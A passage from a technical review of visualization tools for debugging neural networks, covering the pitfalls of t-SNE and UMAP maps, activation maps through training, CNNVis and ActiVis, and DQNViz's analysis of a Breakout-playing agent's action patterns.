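| 500 random points in 100 dimensions, with no clusters | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |
| A closed knot, run five times at perplexity 2 | An unbroken loop twice, false breaks three times |

The error in cluster size follows from the formula for p. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, σ for its points is also about ten times as large, so the difference in spread cancels out of p. Coenen and Pearce warn that people can misread size, gaps and noise in UMAP maps in the same ways, and that these maps also change with the settings.

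A map can mislead even with sensible settings. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's maps unchanged. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 1,000 makes them 1,001 and 1,004, and the distances become 31.64 and 31.69. The addition multiplies every exponential in the formula for p by the same number, which cancels in the division. Both datasets therefore have the same t-SNE maps, although the clusters in the new one are barely separate.

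Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for real gene data from 2,638 cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original data's map. The impostor also keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so a user who looked only at the ranking would miss the difference. The distances in the Projector's neighbour list would reveal it, because they would all be almost equal.

The proof shows that such datasets exist, but not that ordinary embeddings resemble them. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, though, and small changes to them then affect the map a great deal. Bergam and colleagues changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1 per cent and got strikingly different maps. Earlier proofs establish that t-SNE displays clusters that are compact and far enough apart in the data, but a developer can't conclude from a clustered map that the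 embedding itself is clustered.

Critics have compared reading these maps to reading tea leaves. De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as a way of finding things nobody thought to look for, and cite cases in which they exposed wrong labels, duplicated samples and a cluster of retracted papers. These are good uses for debugging because the user can check each suspicion against the original records. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers never to trust what they see in a UMAP map without validating it by experiment.

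### How common misuse is

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 visual analytics papers that use projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, and 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers judged that t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. For comparing distances, cluster densities or the separation between labelled classes, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, which places points so that map distances match the original ones as closely as possible, but many of the papers used t-SNE and UMAP for these tasks. Judging class separation is especially important for debugging because developers often colour a map by class to see how well a network tells the classes apart.

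The review measures how often researchers chose an unsuitable method, not how often they reached a false conclusion. Its ratings also don't account for the methods' settings, which nearly all the papers it drew on left out. About half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were unsuitable too, so replacing t-SNE with PCA everywhere would not solve the problem. The pattern also doesn't hold in every field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found PCA much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business.

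Jeon and colleagues base their advice on outliers on a user study in which people were best at finding them with t-SNE and UMAP. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. A developer looking for corrupted records should therefore also check a PCA map or the original distances.

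Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use projections. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and three chose UMAP partly because they thought reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Misuse had continued after guides to t-SNE and UMAP were published, so the team doubts that more papers will help. They propose software that warns of unsuitable choices. They also propose a routine in which users decide on the task, pick a method and a quality measure that fit it, tune the settings against that measure, and mark the badly placed points on the map. They did not test whether this routine reduces errors.

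### Views built for word analogies

Liu, Bremer and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings*, had already built a tool that marks badly placed points. It colours each word on a t-SNE map by how well the map preserves its neighbours. When the user selects a word, the tool draws lines to its true neighbours, even if they are far away on the map. In one map, the region with the worst-preserved neighbours contained verbs, adverbs and adjectives, while nouns formed tighter groups.

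The rest of the tool deals with analogies such as king to queen and man to woman. If the embedding captures such a relationship, the lines joining the pairs should be roughly parallel. PCA often fails to show this because it ignores the pairing. With singular and plural nouns, it separated animals from fruits, because animals and fruits differ more than "apple" and "apples" do. Liu and colleagues instead find the boundary that best separates the two groups of words, such as singulars and plurals, and use the direction perpendicular to it as the horizontal axis. They choose the vertical axis either to make the joining lines as level as possible or to spread out the words of one group.

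With this method, a clean gap between the groups is no evidence of a relationship, because with about 60 words in 300 dimensions, a separating boundary exists for practically any split, even a random one. Liu and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on many sets of random word pairs and add up the angles between the joining lines in each set. The user can trust the picture more if the lines for the real pairs are much closer to parallel than those for the random ones. Countries and capitals passed this test more clearly than adjectives and their opposites. The team admits that random pairs are an easy standard to beat, and pairs drawn from two random word categories would make a stricter test. The same kind of check would be useful for the Projector's custom axes.

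The tool also plots the angles between pairs in the full embedding. Country and nationality pairs looked nearly parallel under PCA, but the plot showed that most were much less well aligned, which surprised one of the language researchers who used it. Three such researchers gave feedback on the final version, and all said it helped them distinguish errors in the map from errors in the embedding. This is valuable for debugging because a developer who confuses the two may try to repair a model that has nothing wrong with it. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and Liu and colleagues did not ask users to find a known fault.

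### Designs that start from what users do

*Interactive Analysis of Word Vector Embeddings* (Heimerl and Gleicher, 2018) surveyed 111 papers to learn what people do with word embeddings. Few of the seven tasks it found need a map of the whole vocabulary. The tasks are ranking word pairs by similarity, comparing concepts, solving analogies, viewing neighbours, choosing synonyms, placing words on an axis between two concepts, and predicting a word's context.

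To show a word's neighbours, Heimerl and Gleicher place them along a single line according to their distance from that word. The line shows these distances exactly but does not show how far the neighbours are from each other. Heimerl and Gleicher had tried flat maps of 10 to 20 words but could not tell which details were noise. Users can compare embeddings by stacking several lines. With one embedding per decade, the neighbours of "broadcast" changed from words about sowing seed to words about radio, and almost all of them changed between the 1920s and the 1930s.

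Heimerl and Gleicher's most useful example for debugging compares five embeddings trained on Wikipedia with the same method and settings. In four of them, the vector for "aunt" minus "sister" plus "brother" was closest to "uncle". In the fifth, the nearest word was "exciseable". To investigate, they used a grid showing estimates, derived from each model, of how often pairs of words occur together. In the faulty embedding, the row for "aunt" was almost uniform, as if "aunt" were about equally likely to occur with any of the other words.

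This is stronger evidence of a fault than a changed neighbour list, because the stretching that Carrington and colleagues describe can reorder neighbours but does not affect the grid. The odd row therefore reflects a real difference in what the model learned. Heimerl and Gleicher attributed it to chance in training but did not retrain the model to find the cause. They too relied on informal feedback from three experts, one of whom thought the co-occurrence grid useful for debugging.

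### Maps of millions of points

Tools since the Projector have focused on handling larger datasets. Nobody can read every label in a cloud of a million points, so *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) borrows the design of online street maps. It divides a finished projection into four squares, then keeps dividing each square into four until the tiles are small. For text, it labels each tile with words that are common there and rare elsewhere. As the user zooms in, labels for smaller tiles replace the broader ones, and individual points appear over contours that show density. Summarising 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a laptop, and the browser could display 3.6 million points.

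WizMap accepts any projection, so its maps include that projection's errors. If UMAP puts unrelated texts in one tile, WizMap still gives them a shared label, which can make a false cluster look meaningful. The labels also depend on tile size. The paper illustrates the tool with two imagined users and leaves a user study to future work. One imagined user compares text prompts with the pictures an image generator made from them, notices that the two sets are dense in different places, and suspects that the generator is poor at realistic faces. The map alone cannot confirm this, but the user could test it by generating a set of faces.

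By 2025, drawing millions of points had become fairly routine. *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections* (2025) names Nomic Atlas and regl-scatterplot among the tools that do so, and describes overlapping points as a negligible problem once users can zoom and filter. Apple's Embedding Atlas links the map to charts of the underlying data. In *Embedding Atlas* (2025), Ren, Hohman and colleagues test its drawing speed and compare its features with those of rival tools. In their example, a user filters 196,630 wine reviews by country and score, selects a point that lies apart from the rest, and reads the review. The user can then judge from the text whether the wine is unusual, even if the projection has misplaced its point.

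## Following hidden layers through training: projected activations and CNNVis

A hidden layer also turns each input into a vector of activations, so a developer can map these vectors as they would an embedding. A series of maps made during training should show how the layer comes to separate the classes. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues made such maps for image classifiers in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. CNNVis, a tool from about the same time, instead draws the network as a graph of units and connections.

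### Mapping the activations of one layer

Rauber and colleagues trained two networks on each of three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and birds). The first network was fully connected, so each unit took input from every unit in the layer before, and it had four hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The second was convolutional, so its early units each covered a small patch of the image and shared their weights with units that covered other patches. Its last hidden layer had 512 units.

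The team ran the same 2,000 test images through a network, recorded one layer's activations and projected them with t-SNE. They measured how well the map separated the classes using the neighbourhood hit, which is the fraction of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that share its class, averaged over all points. An image of a 3 with four other 3s among its six neighbours scores 0.67. With ten equally common classes, random placement would score about 0.1.

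| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% | |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% | |
| MNIST | Same layer, trained | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% | |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, trained | 52.8% | 77.4% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% | 77.4% |
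| SVHN | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.4% | 79.2% |

Rauber and colleagues were surprised by the untrained network's high score on MNIST. Handwritten digits already form groups as raw pixels, and random weights preserve much of that grouping. A tidy map therefore doesn't prove that training has worked, and a developer needs the map from before training for comparison. A map can also make a network look worse than it is. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 79 per cent of the images correctly although its map looked muddled. The team accepts that poor separation on a map doesn't necessarily mean the task is hard.

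### The two clusters for every digit

On the SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters. When the researchers selected points and looked at the images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. This difference has nothing to do with the digit's identity, so they guessed that removing it would help. They converted every image into a grey picture of its edges, which makes both kinds of digit look alike, and retrained the networks.

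The fully connected network gained 3.96 percentage points, or 1,030 more correct test images, and the convolutional network gained 0.65 points, or 169 images. The double clusters also disappeared. This is one of the few studies of visual tools that trace a pattern on the screen to a retrained network and a measured gain, but it reports a single figure for each network and no variation between runs. The split was clearest on the convolutional network's map, yet that network gained least from removing it, so a conspicuous pattern may have little effect on accuracy.

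The maps also helped with single images. The convolutional network made only two errors on a sample of 2,000 training images, and one of those two images had the wrong label. A list of errors would also have exposed that label, but it would have missed two 7s that the network classified correctly and the map placed among the 1s. Rauber and colleagues suspected that the last layer had memorised these two and that the network would fail on similar 7s, but they did not test this. They also warned that a different random start for t-SNE may add or remove such outliers.

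A second kind of map shows each unit as a point and places units close together if their activations rise and fall together. On the MNIST map, the units that best distinguished 8s from other digits were scattered before training but grouped together afterward. On SVHN, the team found a unit that responded mainly to 3s on light backgrounds, which fits the split they had found among the images.

### Movement that never happened

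To follow a layer through training, a developer might make one t-SNE map per epoch and join each image's positions into a path, but the path can show movement even when no activation has changed. t-SNE's loss depends only on the distances between points, so rotating or flipping the whole map doesn't change it. If an image is at (3, 1) on one map and the next map comes out rotated a quarter turn, the image appears at (−1, 3), about 4.5 units away. The developer could rotate the map back, but t-SNE may also arrange the clusters differently, which no rotation can undo.

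Even when each t-SNE map starts from the previous one, points can move although the activations have not changed. *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE* (Rauber, Falcão and Telea, 2016) tested this approach on 100 identical copies of one set of activations. The points drifted a long way between the first map and the fiftieth because t-SNE had not finished arranging them and continued to do so in each new map. Anyone who read the series as a record of training would have mistaken this movement for learning.

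The earlier study avoided the problem by pooling the activations from epochs 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 into a single map of 12,000 points, so there were no separate maps to rotate relative to each other. However, t-SNE's computing time grows with the square of the number of points, and points from different epochs clutter the map. Hiding all but one epoch leaves gaps that falsely appear meaningful.

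Dynamic t-SNE keeps a separate map for each epoch but computes them all together, with a penalty for movement:

total loss = sum of the t-SNE losses of all the maps + (λ / 2N) × sum of ‖p(i, t) − p(i, t + 1)‖² over all points i and successive epochs t

Here p(i, t) is the position of point i on the map for epoch t, N is the number of points, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rotating one map leaves its t-SNE loss unchanged but lengthens the paths, so the total is lowest when the maps have the same orientation. A point still moves between epochs if the move lowers the t-SNE loss by more than it raises the penalty.

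The team first tried this on ten artificial clusters that only shrank over ten steps. With λ at 0, which is equivalent to mapping each step separately, the clusters changed places from step to step. With λ at 0.1, they stayed in place and shrank. The team then mapped the convolutional network's last hidden layer through 100 epochs of training on SVHN. The largest changes came in the early epochs, when the network's accuracy also rose most, and the aligned maps changed smoothly from one epoch to the next.

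The penalty can also make a network seem to have learned the classes sooner than it did. It discourages points from moving between epochs, so well-separated clusters at a late epoch can pull the earlier maps into clusters too. Rauber and colleagues recommend comparing the maps at λ = 0 with those at a low value. Another check would be to compute the neighbourhood hit for each epoch from the original activations, which the projection does not affect.

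### From paths to flows

In *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad found the bundles of paths too cluttered to read. They aligned their maps using a method designed to preserve all distances, not only those between neighbours. They also replaced the paths with a flow field, a grid of arrows showing the prevailing direction of movement in each area.

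For the fully connected network on MNIST, the arrows between successive hidden layers were faint, which suggested that the later layers contributed little. A network trained with only the first hidden layer reached 98.5 per cent accuracy, against 98.4 for the original, so three of the four layers were unnecessary for this task.

Their reading of CIFAR-10 is less convincing. The fully connected network's field showed hardly any consistent flow between epochs, and Cantareira and colleagues concluded that the network was inadequate for the task. Its accuracy was at most 36 per cent at the epochs they saved. But Rauber and colleagues had reached 53 per cent with the same design, so something in the training or the preparation of the images probably caused part of the failure. The flow field did not show this. It is also ambiguous, because arrows fade both where points stand still and where they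 move in opposite directions.

Later tools use different alignment methods. *NeuroMapper* (2022) runs in a browser and uses a version of UMAP that limits how far an image can move between adjacent epochs. *DeepVisualInsight* (2022) adds a function that converts any position on the map back into a vector of activations, from which a program can compute the network's output. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) maps units instead of images. In its example, a small network trained on MNIST for 300 epochs, the units make large jumps at first and smaller steps later. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the idea to recurrent networks and reports that large changes on the map coincide with changes in accuracy and loss. This is some evidence that the movement is real, though a developer could see the same timing in the loss curve.

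### How CNNVis draws a network

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* presents CNNVis, which Liu, Shi and colleagues built with six deep-learning researchers over twelve months. The program represents a convolutional network as a directed graph, with units as nodes and the connections that carry activations forward as edges. A large network has millions of edges, so CNNVis simplifies the graph in three stages.

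CNNVis first divides the layers into groups, which end wherever the network shrinks the image, and shows one layer from each group. The user can expand a group to see the rest. It then clusters the units in each layer. For every unit, it averages the activation over all training images of each class, which gives ten numbers if there are ten classes. Units with similar numbers go in the same cluster. Each cluster appears as a rectangle packed with the image patches that activate its units most strongly. The user can switch to a matrix with one row per unit and one column per class, coloured by average activation.

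In the last stage, CNNVis bundles the edges. It averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately, because weights of 0.6 and −0.6 would otherwise cancel out and hide a strong connection. It then joins edges that link the same clusters and have similarly large weights, and draws positive edges in green and negative edges in red.

Averaging by class makes the display manageable, but it can hide the kind of split that Rauber and colleagues found. If half the 3s have a light background, a unit with an activation of 1 for those and 0 for the other 3s averages 0.5 over the class, as does a unit with an activation of 0.5 for every 3. If their averages also match for the other digits, CNNVis will put the two units in the same cluster, even though only the first separates the 3s by background.

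### Diagnosing a run that stopped learning

The case studies start from a network with ten convolutional and two fully connected layers that misclassified 11.33 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. One of the researchers replaced its loss function with hinge loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the predicted class. The loss then stuck at about 2.0, far too high for good accuracy. The researcher had spent a long time printing debugging information before giving up.

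With CNNVis, he opened a copy of the network saved after training had stalled and coloured the edges by how much each weight was still changing. Outside the top two layers, the edges were almost invisible, and a line chart confirmed that the weights there had nearly stopped changing. He then coloured the edges by the weights themselves and saw that the vast majority were negative.

He then saw that some activation matrices were essentially blank, which meant that their units had zero activation for every class. The share of such units grew from the lower layers to the higher ones. He found that the sums entering these units, before the step that replaces negative sums with zero, were always negative.

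This explained the stall. The activations each layer receives from the layer before are never negative. If a unit receives 2 and 1 through weights of −0.3 and −0.2, its sum is −0.8 and it outputs 0. Like unit B in the fruit example, it then stops learning. With most units in this state, the network could hardly improve.

The researcher added batch normalisation before each such step. This operation subtracts the average of a unit's sums over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. For example, sums of −3, −2 and −1 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The unit is then active for one image in three and can learn again, even if all its weights are negative. The new network trained properly and reached an error of 9.43 per cent.

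The repair is good evidence that the diagnosis was right, because it acts on the fault that the display exposed. The drop from 11.33 to 9.43 per cent is weaker evidence of the tool's value, because the original network had neither hinge loss nor batch normalisation, and Liu and colleagues do not report how it would have done with batch normalisation alone. The diagnosis also does not explain why the weights became negative. CNNVis showed one saved moment, and all six researchers asked for a version that would follow training as it ran. Three of the six also co-wrote the paper, so their praise for the tool is not independent.

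Another case study found the opposite fault in a version with 20 convolutional layers, which had an error of 14.77 per cent. CNNVis showed several successive layers in which nearly all the weights were positive. The weighted sums in these layers were seldom negative, so the units passed them on unchanged. Together, such layers do little that a single layer could not. The researcher judged them redundant, but the paper reports no test without them.

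The researchers needed an hour or two to learn the tool, and two of them at first mistook a cluster for a single unit. With more than about 100 classes, the matrices become too wide to read.

### Looking for silent units epoch by epoch

*Evolutionary Visual Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2017) presents Deep View, a system that shows some of the training history CNNVis leaves out. It draws a heatmap with a row for each layer and a column for each epoch. The colour shows either density, which measures how much positive activation the units produce, or discriminability, the average distance between a unit's activations for one class and those for another.

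They made a small CIFAR-10 network eight times as wide, and its accuracy fell from 80.2 to 77.8 per cent. The heatmap showed that discriminability fell after the first epoch and that density was very low, and many units in a late layer never became active. The network started to overfit, or memorise its training images, only after epoch 40, so the heatmap gave an early warning. With batch normalisation, the wide network reached 82.4 per cent. But some layers in other networks with batch normalisation also lost discriminability early, and those networks trained well, so a developer who stopped every run with this pattern would discard good ones.

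### ActiVis and everyday use at Facebook

Facebook's engineers needed a tool that could handle text and numerical data as well as images, and networks that changed constantly. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed ActiVis for this purpose with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. A developer adds three function calls to the training code, and a link to ActiVis appears in the company's machine-learning system when training ends.

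The user picks a layer from a diagram of the network and gets a matrix in which each column is a unit. Each row is a single input or the average over a subset, which the user can define by almost any property, such as a word in the text, an age range or a wrong prediction. This partly solves the problem with class averages, because a user who suspects that light and dark backgrounds matter can give each its own row. A t-SNE map beside the matrix may reveal a split that the user had not suspected.

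Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined user whose network classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. The network misclassifies "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as asking for a description, although the answer is a number. The user compares correctly and incorrectly classified questions row by row, then makes a subset of all questions that begin with "What is". The activations for this subset show no clear pattern, which suggests that the network has not learned to tell these questions apart, so she trains new versions that use longer phrases.

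The only evidence from real users comes from three one-hour sessions in which Facebook staff explored their own text classifiers with ActiVis. One participant found that very different texts produced similar activations and that some units were never active, and decided to change the training settings. The paper does not report whether the model improved. The inactive units also needed a further check, because a unit that is inactive for the displayed inputs may respond to rare ones. ActiVis shows about 1,000 inputs by default, and although its subset averages can cover the full dataset, a rare response barely changes an average. The team planned a longer study of how the tool affected work at Facebook. Deployment shows that engineers could fit ActiVis into their routine, but not that it led to better models.

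### Training monitors in 2025 and 2026

Today's commercial monitors mostly plot numbers over time, but some of those numbers describe the network's layers. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy Neptune, whose software lets researchers compare thousands of training runs and analyse measurements across layers (OpenAI, 2025). TechInformed reports that the software tracks thousands of measurements per layer or across layers, which researchers use to debug unstable runs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used the tools for over a year and planned to end access for outside users.

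A developer could have caught the fault in the CNNVis case study without a graph of the network, by plotting the share of silent units in each layer and stopping the run when it climbed. The same curves would not have revealed the light and dark digits in SVHN, because someone had to look at the images behind the points to find them.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began streaming live training runs in late 2026, starting with reinforcement learning. Viewers can see the training curves and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. The curves measure only the tasks in the training run, so O'Shei (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Live training streams bring public debugging to open RL*, that the streams tell engineers whether a model will perform well in use. The checkpoints may be more useful for debugging, because an outsider can run a fixed set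 of inputs through each one and record the hidden layers' activations, as Rauber and colleagues did.

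## DQNViz: finding patterns in how a game-playing agent behaves

Maps of hidden-layer activations work for both image classifiers and game-playing agents. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer at 120,000 moments while trained agents played old Atari games, then drew each moment as a point on a t-SNE map. The map groups similar situations but doesn't show habits, such as moving back and forth pointlessly. In *DQNViz*, Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) built a tool that draws the agent's sequences of actions and searches them for patterns.

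Both tools examine deep Q-network (DQN) agents, and their clearest results come from the game Breakout. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into six rows of bricks. Bricks in the bottom two rows are worth 1 point each, those in the middle two rows 4, and those in the top two rows 7. Each time the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses one of five lives and has to fire a new ball.

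### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Q-learning is a method for estimating how good each action is in each state. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward, with later rewards weighted by γ as before, if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent with accurate estimates only has to pick the action with the highest one. Accurate estimates satisfy the Bellman equation:

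Q(s, a) = average of (r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Here r is the reward that follows the action and s′ is the next state. The average accounts for randomness in the game. Because the equation relates each estimate to the next one, the agent can learn from a single step without waiting for the game to end.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 5, and γ is 0.9. The right-hand side, called the target, is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the agent's current estimate is 5, it is 0.5 below the target, so training raises it.

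Breakout has far too many states for the agent to keep its estimates in a table, as it could in a small game. The input is four successive screens of 84 by 84 grey pixels, because one screen does not show which way the ball is moving. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256 to the power of 28,224 possible inputs. A DQN therefore uses a convolutional network, which takes the four screens and outputs one estimate per action. Its loss is the squared difference between the target and the estimate for the action taken.

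Two additions make training more reliable. The agent stores up to a million of its most recent steps and trains on random samples of them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that learning from successive screens in order is inefficient because they are so alike. The program also computes the targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces about every 1,000 steps. Otherwise, every change to the weights would move the target as well as the estimate.

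An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle early on a mediocre action and never try a better one. A DQN therefore takes a random action with probability ε. In the DQNViz run, ε fell from about 1 to 0.1 over the first million training steps and then stayed there. During test play it was 0.05, so about one action in twenty was random.

### What the map of game states showed

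In the viewer by Zahavy and colleagues, the user can colour the map by the network's value estimate, by time, or by features hand-coded for each game, such as the paddle's position or the number of missing bricks. Clicking a point brings up the game screen and a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the network's output, measured here by the slope of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. The user can step forwards and backwards through the game with two buttons.

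On the Breakout map, one group of clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. Once the agent entered this group, it did not leave until the tunnel was open. The value estimate rose as the tunnel deepened and peaked when it opened, because a ball above the bricks can hit many of them before it comes down. When the researchers coloured the map by time, they also found that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, in which the ball followed a fixed path and hit none of them.

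The viewer also revealed problems in how developers set up DQNs. At the start of a game there are no earlier screens, so the program fills the gap with blank ones. These opening states formed separate clusters with wrong value estimates. In Pacman, states with a visible bonus box worth 100 points had low estimates. The standard DQN limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so the box counted the same as an ordinary item worth 1 point.

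A third problem concerned Breakout's second wall of bricks, which looks the same as the first except for the score at the top of the screen. The best agents scored about 450 of the 896 available points, roughly the value of one wall. Saliency maps highlighted the score's digits, and Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network's estimates depended on them, which kept its skill from carrying over to the second wall. They suggested training an agent without the digits and filling the blank screens with copies of the first one, but report testing neither.

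The order of the states comes from the game log, so projection errors can't explain why the agent stayed among the digging states until it had finished. The clusters are less certain, because the researchers picked them out by eye on a t-SNE map. In a longer version of the paper, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor added an automatic method that assigns each state to a cluster based on the activations of that state and of the states just before and after it, which keeps stretches of continuous play together.

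### From the whole training run to one game

The fullest description of how DQNViz works is in a patent that Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019), two of whom helped design the tool, sought for the payments company Visa. The patent office granted it as *Method, system, and computer program product for implementing reinforcement learning* (2023). Each epoch consists of 250,000 training steps followed by 25,000 steps of test play with the weights fixed, rather than a pass through a dataset, because the agent creates its data by playing. For each test step, the program logs the action, the reward, the screen, the lives left, whether the game ended, whether the action was random, the value estimate and the target. Over 200 epochs, it logs 5 million steps.

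The top level of the display covers the whole run. Line charts show figures such as the average reward per game and the number of games per epoch, and area charts show the mix of actions and rewards. In the run the designers studied, rewards rose and the number of games fell, because better games last longer. The share of 4-point and 7-point hits also grew. Epoch 37 broke the trend, and the designers opened it and found the agent hesitating and standing still for long stretches. By epoch 38 the mix of rewards had improved again.

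The second level breaks one epoch down into its games. In epoch 120, two games had a similar mix of rewards but quite different mixes of actions. A developer therefore has to judge this agent by the order of its moves rather than by how often it moves left or right.

The third level draws each game as a curve of the paddle's distance from the right-hand wall. The program estimates the position from the actions, since about five moves left take the paddle from its starting place to the left wall, and about three moves right take it to the right wall. Colours along the curve show the actions, because a paddle at the left wall may be staying still, firing or trying to move left. Stripes behind the curve mark rewards, lost lives and random actions. Clicking on the curve replays that part of the game as a video.

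In epoch 120, this view showed the agent digging a tunnel and then bouncing the ball above the bricks. The value estimate rose while the agent was digging and fell once the ball was through, because the ball was destroying the most valuable bricks and leaving less to earn. This fits the rise and peak on the earlier t-SNE map.

### Searching strings of actions

A game may last thousands of steps, so DQNViz helps the user find stretches that look alike. It cuts the curves into segments of, for example, 100 steps and compares them using dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even if they run at different speeds. It then groups similar segments into a tree. When the user selects a branch, DQNViz highlights its segments on the curves.

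Once users recognise a pattern, they can describe it in a form that the program can search for in every epoch. DQNViz writes the actions as a string of digits, with 0 for stay, 1 for fire, 2 for right and 3 for left. Wang and colleagues give this example:

`0000012222333312312311000`

The agent stays still for five steps, fires, and moves right four times and left four times. It then fires, moves right once and left once, repeats those three actions, fires twice, and stays still for three steps. A second string holds the points earned at each step. The user searches the strings with regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. An asterisk after a character means "any number of times, including none", a plus sign means "at least once", and {5,} means "at least five times".

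| Pattern | String searched | Expression | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitating | Actions | `(20*30*){5,}` | Right then left, five or more times, with or without stays after each move |
| Repeating | Actions | `3{30,}` | Left, 30 or more times in a row |
| Digging | Rewards | `10+10+40+40+70+7` | Two hits each in the bottom, middle and top rows, with unrewarded steps between them |
| Bouncing | Rewards | `(70+){5,}` | Five or more hits in the top rows and none lower down |

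The string 2320323002323 counts as hesitation because it splits into 23, 203, 2300, 23 and 23. Another example string from Wang and colleagues contains a long run of 33223322…, in which the agent repeatedly moves two steps left and two steps right. Anyone watching would call this hesitation too, but the expression in the table does not match it because it allows only one 2 and one 3 per cycle. A falling count of hesitations could therefore mean only that the agent has switched to wider swings. Changing the expression to `(2+0*3+0*){5,}` would catch both kinds.

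The paddle needs about five moves to reach the left wall from its starting place, so for most of the 30 steps found by the expression for repeated left moves, the agent is pressing against the wall. This may be a fault, but in most of the bouncing episodes the paddle also sat at the far left while the ball hit 7-point bricks overhead. The user needs the reward string to tell the two situations apart.

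Reward strings do not record where a brick was, so a match for the digging expression does not confirm that all six hits widened the same tunnel. The user can confirm this in the video replay, then chart how often the pattern occurs in each epoch. In this run, bouncing became more and more frequent, which suggests that the agent had learned to get the ball above the bricks.

### When to act at random

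The designers saw from the curves that random actions can help or harm a trained agent. Some ended the agent's hesitation, while others moved the paddle the wrong way as it travelled to meet the ball, so the agent lost a life. The patent describes four experiments on when such actions are useful, all in test play with an agent that had finished its 200 epochs.

For the first experiment, the designers turned random actions off. The agent played well for about 1,080 steps, lost a life, and then stayed still for about 15,000 steps until the game crashed. It had not fired a new ball, so nothing on the screen changed, and a network with fixed weights produces the same output for the same input.

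They then wrote a rule that checked the last 20 steps. The program inserted a random action if the agent had earned nothing in that time and had either repeated a single action or gone through the same series of up to seven actions at least three times. This freed the agent when it stood still, but the agent later fell into a longer loop of around 50 steps. The paddle moved between the same two places to return the ball, which followed a fixed path without hitting a brick. The t-SNE viewer had shown much the same fault. Shortening the check to 10 steps did not break the loop.

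For the fourth experiment, the designers lengthened the check to 100 steps and looked for any series of up to 50 actions that occurred twice. They chose 50 because the ball takes at most about 50 steps to travel from the paddle to the bricks and back. Wang and colleagues compared this version with two fixed rates of random action over 25,000 steps, averaging the results of 10 runs.

| Method | Random steps | Games played | Total reward |
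|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 5% | 1,269 | 16.6 | 4,199 |
| Pattern rule | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899 |
| Fixed rate of 2% | 492 | 9.9 | 3,781 |

With the rule, the agent scored 701 more points than with the 5 per cent rate, but it also took 766 fewer random steps, any of which may spoil a good move, so this comparison alone does not explain the higher score. With the 2 per cent rate, the agent took almost the same number of random steps as with the rule but scored 1,118 fewer points, so the rule's advantage came from the timing of its random steps.

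The rewards per game help explain why no fixed rate did as well as the rule. The agent earned about 253 points per game at 5 per cent, 382 at 2 per cent and 430 with the rule. It earned more per game at 2 per cent than at 5 because fewer random steps spoiled its moves. But its games also lasted about 2,500 steps instead of 1,500, probably in part because it stayed stuck in loops longer before a random step freed it. It therefore earned less over the same number of steps.

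This is a good example of a display leading to a measured improvement. The designers could see on the curves how long each loop lasted and why the earlier rules had missed it. However, they tuned the rule by watching the agent fail at Breakout and then tested it on the same game. They did not tune the fixed rates in the same way, and a rate of 3 or 8 per cent might have done better than either of the two they tried. They also do not report how much the results varied across the 10 runs. A simpler rule that ignores patterns and acts at random after 100 steps without reward might have worked as well, but they do not report trying one.

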